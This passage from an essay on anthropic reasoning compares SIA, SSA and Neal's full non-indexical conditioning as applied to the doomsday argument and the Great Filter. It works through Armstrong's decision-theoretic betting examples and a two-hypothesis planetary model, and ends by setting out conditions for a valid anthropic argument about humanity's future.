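| Chance that a site produces an observer | Weight under FNC | Weight under FIC |
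|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 1 |

Under FIC, Alice's existence is evidence only against observers being so rare that there would probably be none. She learns far more under FNC. If she starts by treating every order of magnitude for the chance of life arising at a site as equally likely, she becomes 99.9% sure that the chance is above one in 1,000. Brewer and colleagues find it unacceptable that she could reach this conclusion without leaving a jail cell.

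Despite their result, Grace's argument about the Great Filter still applies to someone who follows FIC. If the reference class includes observers at later stages than ours, FIC favours a late filter, just as SSA does.

### Does a larger reference class change the answer?

Because FIC includes a selection, it needs a reference class. The comparison of *Homo* with *Homo sapiens* already cast doubt on the claim that any large enough class leads to the same conclusions. In Brewer and colleagues' main example, Alice was born in Wales and wants to compare the populations of Wales and the United States. If the class is those two countries, the likelihood is Wales's share of their combined population. If the class is the United Kingdom and North America, the likelihood is Wales's share of that larger population. The second share equals the first multiplied by the fraction of the larger population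 that lives in Wales and the United States, so Brewer and colleagues regard the two calculations as consistent.

The calculations give the same answer only if Alice can learn nothing from that extra fraction about the relative sizes of Wales and the United States. Brewer and colleagues say that such quantities are usually related. Suppose, with invented figures, that Alice knows the United States has 10 million people and thinks Wales is equally likely to have 1 million or 10 million. If the class is the two countries, Wales's share is 1/11 or 1/2, so her birth in Wales favours the larger figure by 5.5 to one. If the class also includes a billion people elsewhere, the odds rise to 9.9 to one. Both classes are large enough for her question, but they give different odds.

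The choice of reference class matters far more for humanity's future, since adding enough extinct creatures to the class removes most of the doomsday shift. Similarly, if the question is how common observers are and the class consists mostly of things whose number doesn't depend on the answer, the chance of being selected hardly varies between hypotheses, and the weights return to the large values in the FNC column.

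Brewer and colleagues warn that FIC turns into FNC if the class is too small, for example if it contains only Alice. But it also turns into FNC if the class is full of irrelevant members. They can't exclude these by requiring members to be conscious, because they say that a reference class needs no intrinsic connection to consciousness and that one could reason the same way about a rock. Somebody still has to decide which things Alice is representative of, and that decision can determine whether there is a doomsday argument.

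### The Noonday argument

*The Noonday Argument*, by the astronomer Brian Lacki, begins with a parable that parodies Gott's interval. A student asks how many people are yet to be born. The teacher answers that, according to Copernicus, we are not at the centre of things, so we are probably not in the middle 5% of all births. Since 109 billion people have been born, the teacher is 95% confident that the number still to come is *not* between 98 and 119 billion, and says it could be zero or many trillions.

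If our position in history is random, the teacher's interval is as sound as Gott's. A random position has a 95% chance of falling outside the middle 5% of history, and the same chance of falling outside the first and last 2.5%, or any other 5% that somebody picks. A 95% confidence interval can therefore include or exclude a vast future, depending on which parts of history strike someone as special.

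Bayes's theorem removes this freedom, but Lacki also uses the parable to find out what drives the Bayesian version. Suppose you don't know your birth rank, but you know exactly how many births before or after the midpoint of history you came. If N people ever live, each possible position has a probability of 1/N, so learning yours would still shift you towards smaller totals. The shift arises because any exact position is less probable in a larger population, whether or not you were born early.

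The penalty therefore applies to all observers, including aliens. Lacki argues that it leads to solipsism, the belief that you are the only being in the world, because no other hypothesis has so few observers. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that yours is the only mind that ever exists, with exactly the experiences you have. If the only alternative is a world of 117 billion people, SSA raises that chance to about one in ten. Brewer and colleagues accept that solipsism fits one person's evidence best, but they regard the evidence as weak, which it wouldn't be if the alternative were a galaxy full of people.

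Lacki's own method is called fine graining with auxiliary indexicals. It divides each theory into detailed hypotheses, described from the outside, about what happens in the universe and what observers see in each place. Indexical facts, such as your being the 60-billionth human, determine how much weight you give to the conclusions that would be right for an observer in each place you might occupy, and the weights change as you learn more about where you are. These facts do not directly count for or against a theory.

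Under this method, the doomsday argument fails when people apply it to themselves, because nobody produced us by a random draw, but it can work for an outsider. If a visitor from another galaxy picked one human at random from all of history, a low birth rank would be evidence of a small total, because the draw would have more possible results in a longer history. The method still uses a reference class of sorts, since Lacki describes the weights as a reference class of possible locations. But that class changes with what you know about your location, and its size doesn't count against populous worlds.

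### Choosing instead of estimating

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) asks which decisions are right and sets aside which probabilities are right. People on both sides have used bets to defend their probabilities, but different beliefs can lead to the same bet.

Suppose a fair coin creates one person on heads and two on tails, in identical rooms. Each person can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed on tails. The two people created by tails are identical, so they will make the same choice. If a buyer gives tails a probability of 1/2 and counts the gains of both people, her expected gain at price x is:

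½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

She should pay up to 2/3 of a pound. If she instead gives tails a probability of 2/3 and counts only her own gain, her expected gain at price x is 2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x = 2/3 − x, so her highest price is the same. An observer could not tell from the price she pays which probability she believed.

Armstrong therefore uses only what both sides accept, including that the coin is fair and that identical people choose alike. The price then depends on what the buyer cares about.

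| What the buyer cares about | Expected gain at price x | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's total welfare | 1 − 3x/2 | 67p |
| The average welfare of the people created | 1/2 − x | 50p |
| Only herself, counting whoever exists on heads as herself | 1/2 − x | 50p |
| Only herself, not counting a different person on heads | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 67p |

The last two rows differ because there are two ways of being selfish. Call the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and suppose heads is equally likely to create either. If Sleeping Beauty is selfish in the first way, she treats Snow White's loss on heads as her own, because their minds would be identical. If she is selfish in the second way, she doesn't care about a world that contains only Snow White. So a selfish person of the first kind acts as if she followed SSA, and someone who cares about total welfare acts as if she followed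 SIA, though they need not disagree about the coin.

The presumptuous philosopher can likewise be understood as someone who cares about everyone's winnings. She bets at enormous odds on the populous universe because vast numbers of philosophers like her would win there too. A selfish philosopher of the first kind bets at even odds. The reference class corresponds to the people a bettor cares about. If the second buyer's average includes many people outside the experiment, the most she will pay rises from 50p towards 67p, just as SSA's answer approaches SIA's when the reference class grows.

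Armstrong applies the idea to the doomsday argument by offering two coupons. One pays £1 if event X happens, which has probability p and would ensure humanity's survival. The other pays £1 if event Y happens, which also has probability p but has nothing to do with survival. If X happens, Ω people will ever live. If not, only ω will. Someone who cares about total welfare values both coupons equally. For someone who cares about average welfare, a pound counts for less in a larger population:

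Value of the X coupon = p/Ω

Value of the Y coupon = p × [p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω]

If p is 1/2 and the totals are 200 trillion and 200 billion, the second coupon is worth about 500 times as much to her. She acts as if survival were very unlikely, although she gives it a 50% chance. Armstrong concludes that this apparent fear of doom results only from caring about averages, and that there is no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence suggests. A selfish person who knows when she was born needn't act this way. If she would receive and enjoy the same pound whatever happened to later generations, she has no reason to prefer either coupon.

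The theory also covers people who are similar but not identical. Under it, they should adopt any belief about how their choices are connected that would come true if they all held it. For example, if two people in the same situation both believe they will choose alike, they may reason their way to the same choice. Someone who thinks only the effects of her own act matter will reject this, because buying her coupon doesn't cause anyone else to buy one.

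One objection is that people still want to know what is likely, such as whether humanity will survive, even when they have nothing to bet on and no decision to make. Armstrong argues that probability is the wrong tool in these cases, because "I expect to see this" can also mean that somebody exactly like me will see it. That is a reasonable point about identical people in identical rooms, but it is less convincing for the doomsday argument, which doesn't involve duplicates.

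Armstrong's calculation also needs a value for p, and he uses the probability an outsider would assign. Leslie and Olum disagree about whether people inside history should use that figure once they know their birth rank. Anyone who does so in effect sides with Olum and Neal.

In *Doomsday and objective chance*, Thomas takes up the question that Armstrong sets aside. He starts from a principle about how a person's confidence should relate to objective chances, such as a fair coin's even chance of landing heads. From this he derives versions of both SIA and the strong self-sampling assumption. Two people with the same evidence could then agree about humanity's prospects even if one cared only about herself and the other about everyone.

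## Where the positions part, and when the reasoning is valid

Most arguments about humanity's future use their own examples and numbers, which makes it hard to see where they really disagree. A single model makes this easier because we can apply every rule to the same worlds and change one assumption at a time.

### One model under every rule

In this example, there are 1,000 planets and two equally likely hypotheses about them. On the early-hard hypothesis, only one planet in 100 produces a civilization like ours, but half of those civilizations succeed, meaning that they survive and spread. On the late-hard hypothesis, half of the planets produce a civilization like ours, but only one in 100 of those civilizations succeeds. For simplicity, the actual numbers equal the expected ones. Each civilization has 10¹¹ people up to our stage, roughly as many as have been born on Earth, and each success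 adds another 10¹⁴ people.

| | Early-hard | Late-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Civilizations that reach our stage | 10 | 500 |
| Civilizations that succeed | 5 | 5 |
| People who live up to our stage | 10¹² | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Everyone who ever lives | 5.01 × 10¹⁴ | 5.5 × 10¹⁴ |

Brewer and colleagues compare a person's evidence to the output of a computer simulation in which observers may or may not arise. If any do, the program picks one at random and prints its details. This is SSA with everyone in the reference class. The observer would come from our stage 0.2% of the time on the early-hard hypothesis and 9.1% of the time on the late-hard hypothesis, so getting someone from our stage favours late-hard by about 45 to one.

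Other programs correspond to other rules. The odds would stay even if the program picked only from people at our stage, or reported only whether any civilization reached our stage, because it would print the same kind of result on either hypothesis. A program that searches for somebody with exactly your memories is 50 times as likely to find one on the late-hard hypothesis, because 50 times as many people might have them. This program corresponds to Neal's full non-indexical conditioning, and SIA gives the same odds.

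| What you take into account | Odds, early-hard to late-hard | Chance that we succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Only that some civilization reached our stage | 1 to 1 | 25.5% |
| SIA or FNC | 1 to 50 | 2.0% |
| SSA over all observers | 1 to 45.5 | 2.1% |
| SSA over observers at our stage | 1 to 1 | 25.5% |
| SIA, if the early-hard world has 50,000 planets | 1 to 1 | 25.5% |

SIA and SSA over all observers nearly agree here because the two worlds have almost the same total population. SIA multiplies SSA's odds by the ratio of the totals, only 1.1, which raises them from 45.5 to 50. In the ordinary doomsday argument, the hypotheses differ in how many people live later, and the same multiplication cancels SSA's shift. If ours were the only civilization ever to exist, SSA over all observers would lower a 25.5% chance of success to about one in 3,000, while SIA would leave it unchanged.

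### Is existing evidence?

Both 25.5% and 2.0% are correct averages, the first over worlds and the second over civilizations. The two worlds together contain 510 civilizations at our stage, of which ten succeed, so if every civilization gave itself a 2.0% chance, the forecasts would match the overall rate. Followers of SIA count this way, by observer. Their opponents count by world, averaging the two worlds' success rates to get 25.5%. No observation could show which method is right, because only one of the worlds is real and we can't collect results from the other.

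The size of the world also matters. If there were only one planet, it would have a 1% chance of producing a civilization on the early-hard hypothesis and a 50% chance on the late-hard one. Learning that a civilization exists would then favour late-hard by 50 to one, even without SIA. With 1,000 planets, at least one civilization is almost certain to arise on either hypothesis, so learning that one exists is hardly evidence for either.

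Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, uses this kind of evidence to argue for larger worlds. He says that if life is extremely rare, its existence supports theories on which many histories are real, such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In the model, someone who was sure of the early-hard hypothesis but unsure whether there was one planet or 1,000 would find that the existence of a civilization favours 1,000 planets by 100 to one. The same evidence would not help her choose between 1,000 planets and 50,000, whereas SIA would favour the larger number by another 50 to one. Baxter's conclusion also depends on treating the existence of life as evidence, whereas some people would take it for granted.

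Thought experiments can be used to challenge either position. Carlsmith describes one in which God tosses a coin and, however it lands, makes ten people in the dark, one in a red jacket and nine in blue. God then kills the nine in blue if the coin landed heads, or the one in red if it landed tails. If you are still alive, the chance that your jacket is red and the coin landed heads is 10% under both SIA and SSA. In a second version, God makes only the person in red on heads or only the nine in blue on tails. The chance of heads is still 10% under SIA, but it is now 50% under SSA. Carlsmith doubts that it should matter whether the missing people died or never lived. A follower of SSA can answer that it does matter, because in the first version you might have been one of the people who died.

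Astronomy and space travel could provide indirect evidence about SIA. According to *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, anyone who accepts SIA should be almost certain that we would meet other civilizations if we left the galaxy. Carlsmith says that people would be strongly tempted to reject SIA if the universe turned out to be finite. But neither failing to meet other civilizations nor finding that the universe is finite would disprove SIA, because someone who accepts it could blame her priors instead.

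### Who belongs in the reference class?

SSA gives us a 2.1% chance of success if the later people in successful civilizations belong in our reference class, and 25.5% if they don't. If only one later person in a hundred is similar enough to us to count, the chance is 8.6%. Neal suggests that having computers in their brains might be enough to exclude our descendants from the class. No observation could tell us whether it would, because people could know every fact about those descendants' brains and still disagree about the class.

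Some reference classes are easier to rule out. In another of Carlsmith's cases, God tosses a coin and creates ten people whichever way it lands. On heads, one gets a red jacket and nine get blue ones. On tails, all ten get red. You see that your jacket is red, which is ten times as likely on tails as on heads. SSA gives the same ratio if the reference class includes all ten people. But if the class includes only people who know they have a red jacket, SSA leaves the odds even, which is plainly wrong. Bostrom accepts that this case needs the wider class, but he prefers a narrow one where it lets him avoid conclusions like those about Adam and the deer.

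Bostrom defends this freedom by comparing reference classes to priors. Reasonable people who start with different priors will still reach similar conclusions given strong evidence. Likewise, some anthropic conclusions may hold for almost any reasonable reference class, while others depend on a particular choice. Carlsmith thinks the comparison helps, but he counts the need for another subjective choice against SSA.

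### Which worlds were possible to begin with?

The last row of the results table shows how much SIA depends on the prior. If the early-hard world has 50,000 planets, 500 of them reach our stage, the same number as in the late-hard world, so SIA no longer favours either hypothesis. But the larger world also contains 250 successes instead of five, so an empty sky should be harder to explain. If each success had a 1% chance of being visible from Earth, the chance of seeing none would be 8% in the early-hard world and 95% in the late-hard one. An empty sky would then lower our chance of success from 25.5% to about 5%.

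That calculation assumes that all 50,000 planets are close enough for us to see their civilizations. If they are spread through 50 times as much space, our neighbourhood contains about five successes on either hypothesis, and the empty sky doesn't help us choose between them. The better reply is to question the assumption that a world where civilizations are rare has more planets. If each hypothesis is equally likely to come with 1,000 planets or 50,000, SIA gives 2.0% again.

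The model also leaves out worlds where nothing is hard. We can add a third hypothesis, as likely as the others, on which half of the planets reach our stage and half of those civilizations succeed. It has as many civilizations at our stage as the late-hard hypothesis, so SIA favours both equally and gives us a 25.7% chance of success. *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* makes clear that SIA supports pessimism only because the whole filter has a minimum size. The empty sky is the evidence for that minimum, and it counts against the third hypothesis, which would produce 250 successes. As Xu points out, it does not also count against the early-hard hypothesis, because an early filter explains it just as well as a late one. Only SIA counts against that hypothesis.

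Observation could largely settle this dispute, unlike the one over the choice of reference class. Suppose explorers examine ten other planets thoroughly enough to find ruins, and discover that none has ever had a civilization. In the original model, this result has a 90% chance under the early-hard hypothesis and a 0.1% chance under the late-hard one. Under every rule in the table, our chance of success would then be between 47% and 50%. So people who disagree about anthropic reasoning can still agree about which evidence to look for, and enough of it would make their disagreement unimportant here.

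Planets too far away to observe are a different case, especially if there are infinitely many. If there are, the odds of 50 to one have no definite meaning unless we compare densities instead of numbers. Carlsmith objects that densities can change if the same people merely move around.

### Are all observers like us counted?

Suppose each successful civilization runs a million simulations of civilizations at our stage. Each world then has about five million simulated civilizations, so the difference between ten natural civilizations in one world and 500 in the other hardly matters. Under SIA, the two hypotheses are again almost equally likely. In a comment, *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*'s author reports a similar result, in which SIA does not imply doom once the model includes simulations of people like us. Our own prospects are still not good, because we are probably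 in a simulation, and the chance that we are one of the natural civilizations that succeed is now about one in a million.

Carlsmith thinks followers of SIA have no good reason to stop at simulations of whole civilizations. An advanced civilization might use all its computers to run your present experience over and over, or Olum's crank might be right about the copies on other planes. These ideas are very improbable, but the number of people in your situation can grow faster than the probability falls. That is a good reason to be cautious about the 2.0%.

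Engineers could find out whether vast simulations are feasible. If physics ruled them out everywhere, this particular objection to the 2.0% would no longer apply. But a working simulation of a person wouldn't show that the simulated person has experiences, and no observation could rule out other planes that are undetectable by definition.

### Conditions for a valid argument

An anthropic argument about the long-run future should meet five conditions, though each has its critics.

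1. **It states its prior and what it treats as selected.** The same two worlds give 2.0% or 25.5% depending on these choices. Brewer and colleagues also warn that SSA presupposes the reasoner's existence, so the prior must already take that existence into account. Neal thinks no selection is needed, and *The Noonday Argument* denies that anybody drew us from a pool, but both still need priors and a clear account of what they are updating on.

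2. **It uses all the evidence, including the date.** If people in the model ignored when they lived, either SIA or SSA over all observers would make them about 95% confident that their civilization succeeds, since successful civilizations contain most of the people. Taking the date into account lowers this to about 2%. Karlin relies on the higher kind of figure when he argues that we probably live in a history that survives, and Miller and Turchin suggest a way to justify it. Brewer and colleagues allow a less detailed description, such as "I am a human observer", but only for questions that are no more detailed. The order in which the evidence arrives shouldn't matter either, which is a problem for Mogensen's argument that our unusual importance predicts an early end.

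3. **Its conclusion is stable across defensible reference classes.** Otherwise the conclusion reflects a choice that no evidence supports. In the model, SSA fails this test unless there is a good reason to include or exclude our descendants. Brewer and colleagues think the class makes no real difference once it is large enough for the question, and Leslie thinks that changing it often just changes the question. Neither view explains away the difference between 2.1% and 25.5%, because the question about our own success is the same in both calculations.

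4. **It does not ignore survival that is itself informative.** If people were more likely to survive on one hypothesis than on another, their survival is evidence. Imagine distant astronomers who picked Earth at random before it had life and then watched it reach our stage. They would favour the late-hard hypothesis by 50 to one, whatever they thought of SIA. Thomas argues that we should reason about past catastrophes as such outsiders would, while Ćirković and colleagues think the historical record misleads us. A follower of SSA has a better case for siding with them about ancient dangers than about recent ones such as nuclear war.

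5. **It does not infer the quality of life from the number of observers.** Success in the model means only surviving and spreading. If one success in ten were very good, the chance of a great future would be 0.2% under SIA and about 2.6% under SSA over observers at our stage. The rules don't change the one in ten, because good and bad successes have equally many people at our stage. Similarly, *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* leaves open whether it would be good or bad for other civilizations to fill the universe. Someone who values the future by adding up everyone's happiness may object that numbers are part of its quality, but she still needs evidence that those people would be happy. The two could be connected if, for example, cruel civilizations ran far more simulations of people like us than kind ones did. SIA would then favour worlds with cruel successes, but only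 because of an added assumption about who runs simulations.
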